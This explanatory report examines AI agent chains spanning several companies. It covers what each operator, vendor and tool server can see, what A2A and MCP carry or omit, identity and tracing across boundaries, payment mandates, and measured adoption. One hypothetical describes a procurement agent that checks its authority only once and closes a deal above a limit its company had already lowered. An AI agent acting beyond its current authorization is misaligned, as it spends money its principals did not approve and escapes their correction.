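# Partial views in AI agent chains that cross company boundaries

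## What is a cross-company agent chain, and what does each party see?

In a cross-company agent chain, AI agents and software tools belonging to two or more companies call one another to carry out a task. One company's agent might request a price from a second company's agent, then call a third company's server to move the money. Each company keeps records of its own part and usually has no access to the rest.

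A cross-company chain is made up of agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) inside software that runs a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with the available tools, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. Two agents form a multi-agent system if one can affect what the other does or knows, whether by a direct message or through a file that both can edit.

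A chain involves several kinds of company. The operator runs an agent, writes its instructions and holds its logs. Many operators rent the language model from a model vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so their software sends text to the vendor's computers and gets text back. A tool server offers agents data or functions, such as a stock database or a payment service, and does not need its own language model. An agent marketplace lets companies list their agents so that others can find them and do business with them. Some marketplace designs only help agents find each other, while others also carry the messages that follow.

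Two open standards connect these pieces. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives an agent a common way to reach tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent find another and hand it a task. Caballar and Stryker's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives the example of a shop that uses both. The shop's inventory agent reads stock levels over MCP, and its ordering agent then places orders with outside suppliers' agents over A2A.

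### One purchase, four companies

Suppose a factory needs 200 pumps. An employee, the human buyer, tells the factory's procurement agent to buy them for no more than €50,000, with delivery within four weeks. The procurement agent asks a supplier's sales agent for an offer, then passes the offer to an outside firm's compliance agent, which checks safety certificates and sanctions lists. The compliance agent finds no problems, so the procurement agent accepts the offer and calls a payment firm's tool server, which pays the supplier through the banks.

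Each negotiating agent works with a figure that the other side would like to know, either the factory's ceiling or the supplier's lowest acceptable price. *WeClawArena* (2026), a test environment for agents with different owners, has a bargaining task built the same way. The buyer's agent reads a purchase request and a budget ledger, and it must keep the budget figures on its owner's side. The final purchase, sale and approval documents must still agree on the item, quantity and unit price.

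The table shows what each party to the pump purchase can observe from its own systems. "Reasoning" means the intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer.

| Party | Prompts | Reasoning | Tool calls | Messages between companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human buyer | Own request | Usually none | Usually none | At most a summary | What the factory bought, at what price; later, the pumps |
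| Factory (procurement agent) | Its own agent's | As much as its vendor returns | Its own agent's, including the payment call | With all three other companies | Order, compliance verdict, payment receipt |
| Supplier (sales agent) | Its own agent's | As much as its vendor returns | Its own agent's, such as stock and price look-ups | With the factory only | Order and incoming money |
| Compliance firm (checking agent) | Its own agent's | As much as its vendor returns | Its own agent's, such as searches of sanctions lists | With the factory only | Its own verdict, but not whether the sale went ahead |
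| Payment firm (tool server) | None; the server runs no language model | None | The payment request and how its server handled it | With the factory only | Payment made or refused |
| Each agent's model vendor | Those in that agent's model calls | The full text the model generates | Calls the model writes, and results the operator sends back | Only those the operator puts into a model call | Only what later model calls mention |

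The person who wanted the pumps sees the least of how the purchase happened. Operators can also lack part of their own agents' records, because some vendors return only a summary of the reasoning.

A gap in a row can matter even when every company does its job. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) describes such a case with nearly the same parties, a buyer, a supplier and a compliance service. The supplier revises its offer after the compliance check, and the buyer accepts the revised terms. One log then holds a valid check and another holds a valid acceptance, but nothing ties the check to the version the buyer accepted. If the supplier's revised offer put a cheaper seal in the pumps, the factory could discover the mismatch because it received both versions, but the compliance firm could not.

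### What model vendors hold, and whether they may join two halves

The last row of the table follows *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026). For each model call, the vendor receives an input and returns an output, and it can log both with the time, the session and the customer's account. It does not see the agent's actions in the world, the tools themselves, or any processing that the operator does before the call. The sales agent's vendor can therefore see the model write a query to the stock database and see the answer that the supplier's software places in the next prompt, but it cannot check that the database returned that answer. If a supplier runs an open model on its own machines, there is no outside vendor, and this row does not apply to its agent.

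Vendors mostly keep data for a short time. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, and longer if the law or the protection of others requires it. Some features store more, such as the conversations service, which keeps a saved conversation until the customer deletes it. Approved customers can get zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the abuse logs, with some exceptions. Data sent on to an MCP server falls under that server's own retention policy.

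Anthropic similarly deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days by default, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* It keeps them longer if it needs them to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law, or if it has agreed different terms with the customer. Under a zero-retention agreement, it stores them only for legal reasons or to combat misuse, though it still keeps the results of its automatic safety classifiers. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models on every platform that offers them, even for customers with zero-retention agreements, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). If the pumps start to leak in the third month, the vendors' copies of the negotiation will probably be gone.

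If the factory and the supplier rent their models from the same vendor, the vendor's computers hold both the factory's ceiling and the supplier's lowest price, under separate accounts. The vendor could conceivably match the two sessions, because the sales agent's offer is an output in one log and, unless the factory's software rewrites it, appears word for word as an input in the other. But the sessions may not share an identifier, in which case the vendor would have to search by text and time.

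Whether it may do so depends on the purpose. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* lets the company use customer content to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Anthropic gives a related reason for its rule on Mythos-class models, which is that it can detect some attacks only by analysing many requests together. Investigating whether one customer's agent was defrauding another customer would plausibly fit both companies' stated purposes.

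If the problem is an honest mistake over a pump seal, however, Anthropic could not hand the supplier's half to the factory unless the supplier agreed or a law or a court or administrative order required it. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer's inputs and outputs are that customer's confidential information. Anthropic may use them only to exercise its rights and meet its obligations under the contract, and may share them only with its own staff, agents and advisers who need them.

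Personal data carries an extra restriction. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) bars the company from combining one customer's personal data with personal data from others, except as data protection law permits. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) sets a similar limit on data covered by California's consumer privacy act, except where the customer directs the combination for a purpose the act allows. These clauses would cover the names and email addresses in the negotiation, but not the price of a pump.

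These are standard terms, and a large customer may negotiate others. Even when both companies use the same model, one party doesn't always hold both halves. If the factory uses a Mythos-class model through Google's cloud and the supplier uses it through Amazon Bedrock, the retained data stays in two separate clouds.

### Partial views as a graph

The table describes one purchase. We can define a partial view for any chain by drawing the chain as a graph. Each agent and each tool server is a node, labelled with the company that runs it. An edge joins two nodes that exchange messages, and it crosses a company boundary when the nodes have different labels. The inside of a node is everything its operator holds there: instructions, reasoning, tool calls, memory and logs.

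A party's partial view is the inside of its own nodes, plus the messages on every edge that touches them. In symbols, let N(p) be the set of nodes that party p runs and E(p) the set of edges with at least one end in N(p). Then

view(p) = the inside of every node in N(p) + the messages on every edge in E(p).

Model vendors do not have their own nodes. Reid and colleagues treat an operator and its vendor as jointly deploying a single agent, and on that reading a vendor sees part of what happens inside one node. A marketplace that carries messages does have its own node, because traffic passes through it.

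The definition describes the most a party can observe directly. A company that logs carelessly, or deletes its logs after a month, keeps less than this. A party can also receive reports about distant parts of the chain, as when the supplier tells the factory that a warehouse has confirmed the stock. The factory then has only the supplier's account of the confirmation, which may be wrong.

What happens inside a node can decide the outcome even when the messages look normal. In an invented case from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its procurement agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its access system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller sees a buyer's agent accept an offer, and nothing on the edge between the two companies would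 reveal the problem.

The share of a chain that one company can see depends on the chain's shape. Count everything that passes between two neighbouring companies as one exchange, and let each company run one node. In a line of n companies, where the first calls the second, the second calls the third and so on, there are n − 1 exchanges. A company at either end takes part in one of them and a company in the middle takes part in two. For a line of three or more companies, then, the largest share of exchanges that any company sees is

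2 / (n − 1).

In a chain of three companies, the middle one sees everything that passes between companies. In a chain of five, each company sees at most two of the four exchanges, or half. With nine companies, the maximum is two of eight, or a quarter, and with 22 it is less than a tenth.

Pooling records helps more than these fractions suggest, because each middle company has records of the exchanges on both sides of it. In a line of five, the second and fourth companies together hold every exchange. In a line of any length, half the companies (rounded down) are enough if they are every other company, starting with the second. To show what happened inside every company, all of them would have to open their logs.

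In a star, one company, the hub, deals with each of the others, and the others do not deal with one another. There are again n − 1 exchanges. The hub sees all of them, while each outer company sees only its own, which is one in four when n is five and one in eight when n is nine. But like every other company, the hub can see inside only one of the n nodes, its own.

Eberhardt and Habiba found the same pattern in a practical design, in which an airline books stranded passengers into three competing hotels and no hotel may see another's terms. Under that rule, each hotel was permitted to see only its own dealings with the airline, and only the airline could correlate the three deals. This was a design study with a small sandbox, so it shows what follows from the confidentiality rule rather than how a live booking system behaves.

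The pump purchase is also a star with four companies. The factory is the hub, so it sees all three exchanges. If the supplier's agent sends its safety certificates directly to the compliance agent, the factory sees only three of the four exchanges. If the sales agent also asks a warehouse company's agent about stock, the factory sees three of five.

The factory may not even know that the fifth exists. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The caller gets a card describing the agent, a task number and the states that the task passes through, but nothing about the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The factory can see the state "working" both when the supplier's agent is handling a task alone and when it has farmed the task out to three other companies. Someone who can draw the whole graph can use the fractions above, but a company inside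 a real chain often cannot work out its own share because it does not know n.

### How a one-company system differs

Agents within one company can also lose information between them. Each works from its own context, and by default no single record holds the whole task. Unlike in a cross-company chain, though, one company can log every agent's actions, hand-offs and intermediate results, and read them side by side.

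Reid and colleagues illustrate an ordinary case of the problem with a travel request. A contractor asks the company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent a plain-text request that omits the contractor's location and the class to book. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If one company runs both agents and has logged them properly, an investigator can find the incomplete request in one log and the booking agent's assumption in the other.

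If the booking agent belongs to an outside travel agency, the mistake is the same, but the evidence is divided between two companies. The employer can show what its chatbot sent, but only the agency can show what its agent assumed. Reid and colleagues call this cross-organisational opacity, meaning that each organisation's logs, identity system and monitoring stay inside that organisation and, by default, do not work with those of the others.

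A company that owns every agent in a chain has the right to inspect all of them, but it can't recover the booking agent's assumptions if it never logged them. A company can also be wrong about whether its system is cross-company. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers becomes part of a larger system once a customer sends an agent in their place. The pump supplier might run a sales chat meant for people, assume that every agent involved is its own, and not realize that it joined a cross-company chain when the first customer's agent logged in.

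## What do the protocols carry across a company boundary, and what do they leave out?

A2A and MCP carry requests and results between companies, along with identifiers that let each side match a reply to its request. Neither requires a company to pass on who first asked for the work, why its agent made a request, or how its agent reached an answer. Companies can add some of this information through optional fields and extensions, but only if both sides support them.

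### One A2A task, step by step

Under version 1.0 of A2A, the factory's request for a pump offer starts with an agent card, a file that the supplier publishes about its sales agent. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets a standard address for the card on the supplier's website, though the factory may also find it in a registry. The card must include the agent's name, its skills and the web addresses where it takes requests. It can optionally name the company behind the agent and carry a digital signature, which lets the factory check who issued the card and whether anyone has altered it.

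The procurement agent then sends a message, which can hold text, files or structured data. The sales agent can answer a simple question with another message. For longer work, it opens a task and returns a taskId, which identifies the task, and a contextId, which groups it with other tasks and messages in the same conversation. Only the receiving agent can create a taskId, and it usually creates the contextId too.

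While the sales agent works on the offer, the task's state is "submitted" or "working". If the agent needs a delivery address, it changes the state to "input-required", and the procurement agent answers in a new message with the same taskId. Another state, "auth-required", means the agent needs a credential or someone's approval before it can continue. The task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The sales agent returns the offer as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output, with its own identifier.

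Nobody can reopen a completed task. If the factory wants a lower price, the sales agent opens a new task in the same context, and the procurement agent can cite the earlier taskId in its message. An investigator could use that reference to find both versions of the offer, but not to tell which version the compliance firm had checked.

Both companies can log every message, state change and artifact they exchange, as the project's guidance in *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* recommends. The factory has good reason to keep its own copy, because A2A lets the supplier's agent decide which messages stay in the task's stored history. The specification warns clients not to rely on that history unless the two sides have separately agreed on it.

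The identifiers also go no further than the next company. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* describes a client that calls one broker (an agent that passes work to other agents), which then calls a second. The second broker creates a new taskId and contextId. The first broker records which pair corresponds to which, and the client never receives the second pair. If the pump supplier's agent asks a warehouse company's agent about stock, the factory's taskId need not appear in the warehouse's log, and only the supplier can connect the two tasks.

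### Opaque execution

A2A is designed so that agents need not share their "internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations", a principle called opaque execution. This lets companies connect agents built with different software and lets the supplier sell pumps through its agent without exposing its price rules or stock system.

The principle allows an agent to send a full account of its work if its operator wants it to, and extensions exist for this purpose. But an agent that sends only the finished offer also complies with A2A, so the factory can't treat a missing explanation as a sign that something went wrong.

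### One MCP tool call

The payment at the end of the purchase goes over MCP. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the latest release of the standard on July 28. The factory's software asks the payment server for a list of its tools and gets back each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The procurement agent's model picks a tool, perhaps called "make_payment", and the software sends a request with an ID, the tool's name and the arguments, such as the payee and the amount.

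The server's reply repeats the request ID and contains either a result, such as a receipt, or an error. The server can also reply that it needs more input, such as a person's confirmation, as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) explains. The factory's software then repeats the call under a new ID, with the answer attached.

Every request also has a metadata field. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires callers to fill in the protocol version and the features their software supports. Callers may also name their software, but the protocol does not verify the name, so an entry such as "procurement-agent 2.1" in the payment firm's log shows only what the caller wrote. The payment firm has to check the caller's credentials to find out who is calling.

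The July release also removed sessions, which had tied a series of calls together, so the server now treats each request separately. If a payment takes two calls, the first returns a handle, such as a payment number, and the agent includes it in the second. Months later, the two companies could match their logs more easily by payment number than by request ID, because a caller can reuse a request ID once it has received the answer.

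Besides the call and its result, the factory can log which tools were available, and the payment firm can log the credentials that came with the request. A network gateway can also record the name of the tool the agent called without opening the message, because the new release puts that name in a web header.

### What stays behind

Neither protocol passes on the five things in this table by default.

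| Left out | What crosses instead | Who could supply it in the pump purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Who first asked | Credentials of the calling agent or its company | The factory, which knows the employee |
| The authority behind the request | Credentials that show what the caller may do in general | The factory, which knows the €50,000 limit |
| The source of a claim | The claim, with sources only if the agent adds them | The supplier, which knows where its stock figure came from |
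| Why the caller chose this counterpart | Nothing | The factory, if its agent recorded the comparison |
| What the caller did with the result | Nothing, unless the caller sends another message | The factory, which knows whether it relied on the compliance verdict |

The second row matters most when money is involved. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, notes that an A2A task carries no declared intent. A server that grants access by tool name will let an authorized agent call the payment tool whether it is paying for pumps or for something nobody ordered. AGNTCY's own access control enforces standing authority, which is what an agent may do at any time, but authority that covers a single task is still under development.

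A2A lets an agent request authority by setting its task to "auth-required". The client that receives the request can pass it to its own client in the same way, until someone who can approve it answers. This only helps if the agent realizes that it needs permission. The procurement agent that checked its spending limit only once, before the company lowered it, would have had no reason to ask.

Sources are easier to add. The A2A specification illustrates its extension mechanism with a citations extension, which attaches a source's title, link and relevant passage to a summary. An agent that doesn't support the extension will normally ignore it and answer without citations.

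An agent usually chooses its counterpart before sending the first message. Suppose the factory's procurement agent read three suppliers' cards and picked the one with the most persuasive description. The chosen supplier would receive an ordinary request, and the other two might see only that someone had downloaded their cards. Any evidence that the choice was a bad one would be in the factory's logs, and the factory might not have recorded it.

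### Eon's experience in production

Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (August 2026) describes how Eon, a cloud data company, ran into two of these gaps. Eon's assistant, Buzz, answers questions about a company's data by routing them to specialist agents. About twenty of these agents run inside one service. Eon put others behind A2A, partly because customers may want to plug in agents whose code Eon will never see.

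A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking, so the remote agent answered as a general service account. That affected the answers, because a term such as "active customer" can mean different things to different teams and regions. As a workaround, Eon's engineers wrote the user's identity into the contextId, and the remote agent reads it from there.

They could do that because Eon runs the agents at both ends. Version 1.0 discourages clients from making up their own contextId unless they know how the server will process it. A name inside an identifier would also prove little between companies that don't know each other, since the caller could write any name there.

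The larger gap was provenance, the record of where an answer came from. In Eon's example, an agent reports that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week. Eon's agents interpret the rows themselves when they fetch data over MCP, but when they ask another agent over A2A, that agent chooses the tables and decides what counts as a success. Someone who receives only the number can't check those choices. Eon wrote an extension that sends details about the data along with the answer.

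This is one company's experience. Eon was still running version 0.3 of A2A at the time, and it would choose A2A again. Moving to 1.0 would not fix either problem by itself, because its message and task formats have no dedicated field for the original asker and don't require sources. Two companies could record the asker and the sources in the free-form metadata fields if they agreed on a format.

### How a user's identity disappears after two hops

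A2A relies on ordinary web security to handle identity. A calling agent often presents an access token, a credential that an authorization server issues after checking who is asking. A token should work only for the service it was made for, so an agent can't just forward the one it received. MCP's authorization rules forbid servers from passing a client's token on to another service.

In the pump purchase, the employee signs in, and the factory's authorization server issues a token with the employee's name. The supplier does not accept the factory's tokens, so the procurement agent gets a new one from the supplier's authorization server, which identifies the procurement agent but not the employee. The sales agent then asks the warehouse company's agent about stock, using a third token that identifies only the sales agent. The warehouse company therefore has no record of the employee or the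 factory, even though every company checked its caller properly.

The employee could sign in with the supplier directly, which would put their name in the second token, but the third would still omit it. OAuth, the standard behind most of these tokens, also has a token exchange procedure, published in 2020 by the internet standards body IETF as RFC 8693. An authorization server exchanges one token for another that names both the user and the agent acting for them, and the new token can also list earlier agents in the chain. This works across companies only if each authorization server trusts the one before it. Even then, the list of earlier agents is only informational, and services must not use it to decide whether to grant access.

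AGNTCY identifies another obstacle between organizations. The supplier's authorization server has to recognize the factory's software before issuing it a token. The preferred way to do this in MCP is now Client ID Metadata Documents, in which the software's ID is a web address where its operator publishes details about it. The supplier can then link the procurement agent to a domain the factory controls, but it still doesn't learn which employee wanted the pumps.

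Kube Agentic Networking, a group working on agent traffic in the Kubernetes server software, has proposed using W3C Baggage, a web header that services can forward from one call to the next, to carry the ID of the user who delegated authority. The ID would reach the warehouse if the supplier forwarded the header. Any company along the way could read or change the ID, so it would be a useful lead for an investigator but weak evidence in a dispute.

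### Logs and trace identifiers

Even without the employee's name, the companies could later join their records if they had all logged the same identifier. Duraphe says MCP does too little to make this happen, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, an analysis that the privacy association IAPP published in September 2026. According to Duraphe, the July release improved control over which agents may reach which systems, but MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging.

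Distributed tracing is the usual way to follow a request through many services. The first service creates a random trace ID and an ID for its own step, and sends both with its request. The next service keeps the trace ID, creates a new step ID and records the previous step as its parent. Someone who later collects the records can use these IDs to put them in order. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardized the format in Trace Context, whose main header holds a version number, the trace ID, the sender's step ID and a few flags.

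The criticism is too strong on tracing. The July release of MCP reserves metadata keys for this header and related ones, and requires any values to follow the W3C formats. But callers can leave the keys empty, and servers don't have to record them. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* likewise recommends that agents forward trace IDs in web headers.

The criticism of logging is better supported. MCP advises callers to log their tool use for audits, but the advice doesn't specify what an entry should contain or how long to keep it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also deprecates the feature that lets a server send log messages to its caller, though it will keep working for at least a year. The suggested replacement for remote servers is OpenTelemetry, a common toolkit for recording traces and logs. The payment firm would typically use it to send records to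 its own monitoring system, where the factory can't read them.

Traces also tend to break at company boundaries. The Trace Context standard allows a service at the entrance to a secure network to discard the incoming trace ID and start a new trace, and it gives security reasons for this. An outsider could send forged IDs that scramble a company's monitoring data, or request so much tracing that it overloads the system or runs up the bill. The accompanying vendor data could also leak confidential information. OpenTelemetry lets the service start a new trace but store a link to the old one. A supplier that did this would protect its own monitoring and still leave a link for an investigator to follow.

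A shared trace ID doesn't give either company access to the other's records. Aion publishes a tracing extension for A2A in which each agent sends the trace ID forward and servers leave trace data out of their answers. Investigators are supposed to match the records in a shared logging system, which competing companies are unlikely to have.

Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an extension that sends back the log itself. The agent returns a list of the tools and other agents it called, and if one of those agents also supports the extension, its list can appear inside the first. The factory could then see that the sales agent had consulted a warehouse, but it would still be relying on the supplier's description of its own work. Proposals for signed traces try to address this problem.

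### What payment mandates add

Payment protocols do more to carry authority across the boundary. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, conveys a buyer's authority in a digitally signed document called a mandate. Anyone with the signer's public key can check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the document since.

The first version of AP2 has three kinds of mandate. In an intent mandate, the user states what an agent may buy while the user is away, with limits such as a maximum price and a deadline. A cart mandate fixes the exact goods and price. The seller signs it, and then the user approves it. A payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

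With an intent mandate, the payment firm could check the employee's €50,000 limit directly instead of trusting the procurement agent. But if the agent also showed the mandate to the supplier, the supplier would learn the factory's limit during the negotiation.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and Stripe released in the same month, limits the payment instead. The agent buys through the seller's own checkout with a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a set amount and until a set time. The token caps the possible loss, but it doesn't include a signed statement of what the user wanted. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google introduced with Shopify and several retailers in January 2026, covers more of the sale, including checkout and orders. It can run over A2A or MCP, and sellers who want AP2 mandates can add them through an extension.

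A valid mandate proves that a particular key signed particular terms, but not that the right person used the key, that the employee had the company's permission to spend the money, or that the agent chose well. Every signature will be valid even if a misleading product page persuades the procurement agent to buy poor pumps within its budget.

The supplier's cheaper seal would pass the same check if the cart listed only 200 pumps and a price. If the cart named the seal, the signatures would show which version of the offer both companies had accepted, and the supplier would find it hard to deny making that offer. But the signatures would not show which version the compliance firm had approved unless its verdict also identified the exact offer.

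## Where do such chains run today, and how common are they?

Agents already call other companies' systems, mostly to use a tool or to buy data for a few cents. Software companies say agents from different businesses also hand each other work over A2A, but they have published little detail. Researchers counted tool servers, listings and payments in 2026, but nobody seems to have counted the tasks that cross company boundaries.

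The table sets out five arrangements. The last column follows from who runs each system and assumes that everyone keeps logs.

| Arrangement | Who operates what | Who holds which logs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tool servers | One company runs the agent, another the tool server | The agent's operator has its prompts and calls; the server's operator has the calls it received and how it handled them |
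| Business software agents linked by A2A | Each software vendor runs its own agent, often for the same customer | Each vendor has its own agent's logs; the customer has whatever the vendors share |
| Agent marketplaces | The marketplace runs the catalogue; the seller or the buyer runs the agent | The marketplace has listings and sales; whoever runs the agent has the record of its work |
| Shopping and payment agents | An AI company or the buyer runs the agent, the merchant runs the shop, and a payment firm moves the money | Each has its own part: the conversation, the order or the payment |
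| Open registries | Anyone can run an agent; the registry is public | Everyone can read registrations and ratings; the two operators keep their messages and work |

### Outside tool servers

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, lists the work-management company Asana and Griffin Bank among the publishers of MCP tools. When a customer's agent creates a task through Asana's server, Asana can log the call, but the reason for it stays in the customer's logs.

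*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that the official public registry of MCP servers listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, based on a download of every entry. Many of these servers involve no second company when they run. About 73% of the version records offered a package to install, and only 36% gave the address of a remote server (some gave both). A package usually runs on the user's own machine, so calling it crosses no company boundary unless the package contacts an outside service.

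Of the 17,190 servers with a usable link to the code-hosting site GitHub, 2,548 (about 15%) linked to code that was no longer there. Kraishan did not start the servers or check whether anyone used them. Another 370 servers had kept their registry name but moved their remote address to a different host, and MCP does not alert existing users to such a move. So a server's name in an old log may not show which machine responded.

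*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for running servers. The researchers used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 candidates, then sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection. Of these, 7,973 answered correctly, and a manual check of 100 of those found one false positive. About 41% of the live servers let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of a random sample of these open servers were tests or demonstrations.

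Other methods give very different totals. *Exposed by Design* (2026) drew on eleven sources, including software package registries and MCP directories, and confirmed about 640 active servers in July 2026. It also cites Censys, a company that scans the internet, which estimated more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints in May. None of these methods would find a server reachable only from inside a company's network.

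Stein's study comes closest to measuring use. It covers 177,436 tools published on GitHub and Smithery, an MCP marketplace, between November 2024 and February 2026, with download counts for 3,854 of the servers that offer them. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of use during that period.

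Download counts don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. They also miss much of the cross-company use, because a customer can connect to a remote server without downloading anything.

### Business agents linked by A2A

The business software companies ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use A2A to connect workflows across their products, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). A customer of both ServiceNow and SAP could have the two vendors' agents pass work to each other. Each vendor would log its own agent, so the customer would need records from both to follow the work.

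The same announcement reports backing from more than 150 organizations and production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. It doesn't give the number of tasks or company pairs. An organization can back a protocol without running an agent, and a company that uses A2A may be connecting only its own agents, as Eon mostly does.

Google staff have given different accounts of adoption. In *Your agents are leaving the building* (Grannis, 2026), a Google Cloud article from March, Ashwin Ram wrote that business agents already work with those of partners and suppliers, but named no companies. At a panel of protocol maintainers later in the year, Google's Kuba Herczyński said that "everybody really is experimenting this year", although quite a few companies were starting to put agents into production. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon* also records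 that some organizations described running agent applications at scale. The panel discussed an economy of agents that trade with one another as a future prospect whose form was still unclear.

Online advertising has a more specific design for cross-company use. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes an advertising agency running a buyer agent, which reads the card of a publisher's seller agent and sends it a proposed deal. IAB Tech Lab, which develops technical standards for the industry, has built reference agents that mainly use MCP and use A2A for conversational questions. The agency would hold its client's budget and the publisher would hold its own pricing rules, much like the two sides of the pump purchase. The reference agents show how such deals could work but don't indicate how many take place.

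Public agent cards are rare. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, tried the standard card address on 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The true number of A2A agents is certainly higher, because the search couldn't reach private registries or internal networks and accepted only cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires. An agent still running version 0.3, like Eon's, could fail that test even with a public card. The low count still suggests that few companies invite unknown agents to connect through their main website.

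### Agent marketplaces

Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Salesforce all run marketplaces where other companies list agents. The marketplace operator knows who bought which agent, but it sees the agent's work only if it also hosts the agent or carries its messages. If the pump factory bought a compliance agent and installed it in its own cloud account, the factory would hold the logs. If the seller hosted the agent instead, the seller would hold the logs, and the chain would cross another company boundary.

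Researchers have examined smaller, open catalogues in more detail. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, runs one called Bazaar, where sellers list data and online services that agents can pay for. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected its listings in June 2026 and compared them with public payment records, focusing on the 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, a blockchain (a shared public ledger).

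Those listings led to only 811 different payment addresses, and two websites that generate listings from templates had produced 77% of them. Of these addresses, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. The median lifetime income among the 624 was $3.96.

The researchers also sent one request to one address on each of the 910 web hosts behind the listings. Just over half, 474, replied with a request for payment, as a working service should. Some of the others may have been down only briefly or may have needed a different kind of request.

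*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) analyzed 8,401 valid projects from six MCP marketplaces and classed more than half as abandoned or of low value. The number of listings in an open catalogue is therefore a poor guide to how many services an agent could use.

### Shopping and payment agents

In September 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users in the United States buy from Etsy sellers inside the chat, using the Agentic Commerce Protocol. OpenAI has the conversation that led to each purchase, the seller has the order, and the payment company has the charge.

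Payments over x402, a protocol for small automatic purchases, are easier to count because they leave a public record. The seller's server answers a request with a price and the web status code 402, "Payment Required". The buyer's agent signs an authorization to pay in a digital currency tied to the dollar. A third company, the facilitator, submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the network fee. Anyone can see the paying and receiving addresses, the amount and the time, but only the buyer and seller know what was sold and why.

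Ling and colleagues found 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million. They then traced where the money came from and where it went:

- In 21% of payments, an account paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. The researchers called these fictitious.
- In 64%, the money stayed within a group of linked accounts. Some of these may be the internal bookkeeping of a company that manages many customers' wallets.
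- In the remaining 15%, the money reached an account outside any group the researchers could identify.

The fictitious payments made up 54% of the total value, so at most $20.3 million could be genuine trade. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to a service named in Coinbase's catalogue. Inflating the count is cheap because the facilitators pay the fees. The researchers estimate that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in network fees.

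Even a genuine payment doesn't show that an AI agent made it, since an ordinary script can pay for data in the same way.

A later count recorded 11.6 million payments on Base in about 30 days up to early August 2026, worth $639,049 in total, or about 5.5 cents each. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, without removing fictitious payments. The factory's €50,000 pump order would be worth more than two days of these payments.

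Jin and colleagues later counted an average of 388,000 payments a day, down from 488,000 in the earlier study by Ling and colleagues. That may not be a real decline, because Jin and colleagues tracked 21 facilitators, compared with 30 in the earlier study.

### Open registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries where agents can look up other agents they don't know. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and soon spread to other blockchains. Anyone can register an agent and link to a file that describes it and gives its A2A, MCP or web addresses. Other users can rate the agent.

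Most early registrations did not lead to a working agent. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, and retrieved the linked files.

| Blockchain | Registered agents | With a valid file and a live service address |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% |

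In total, roughly 12,000 of the 173,000 entries were usable. On Ethereum, 53% of the entries did not link to a file, and nearly half came from transactions that registered several agents at once.

The ratings are also weak evidence of real dealings. Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated fake accounts among 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain.

Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 agents registered on 26 blockchains by August 3. Their totals for Ethereum and Base are lower than the May figures, so the two studies must have counted differently, and comparing their totals would not give a reliable growth rate.

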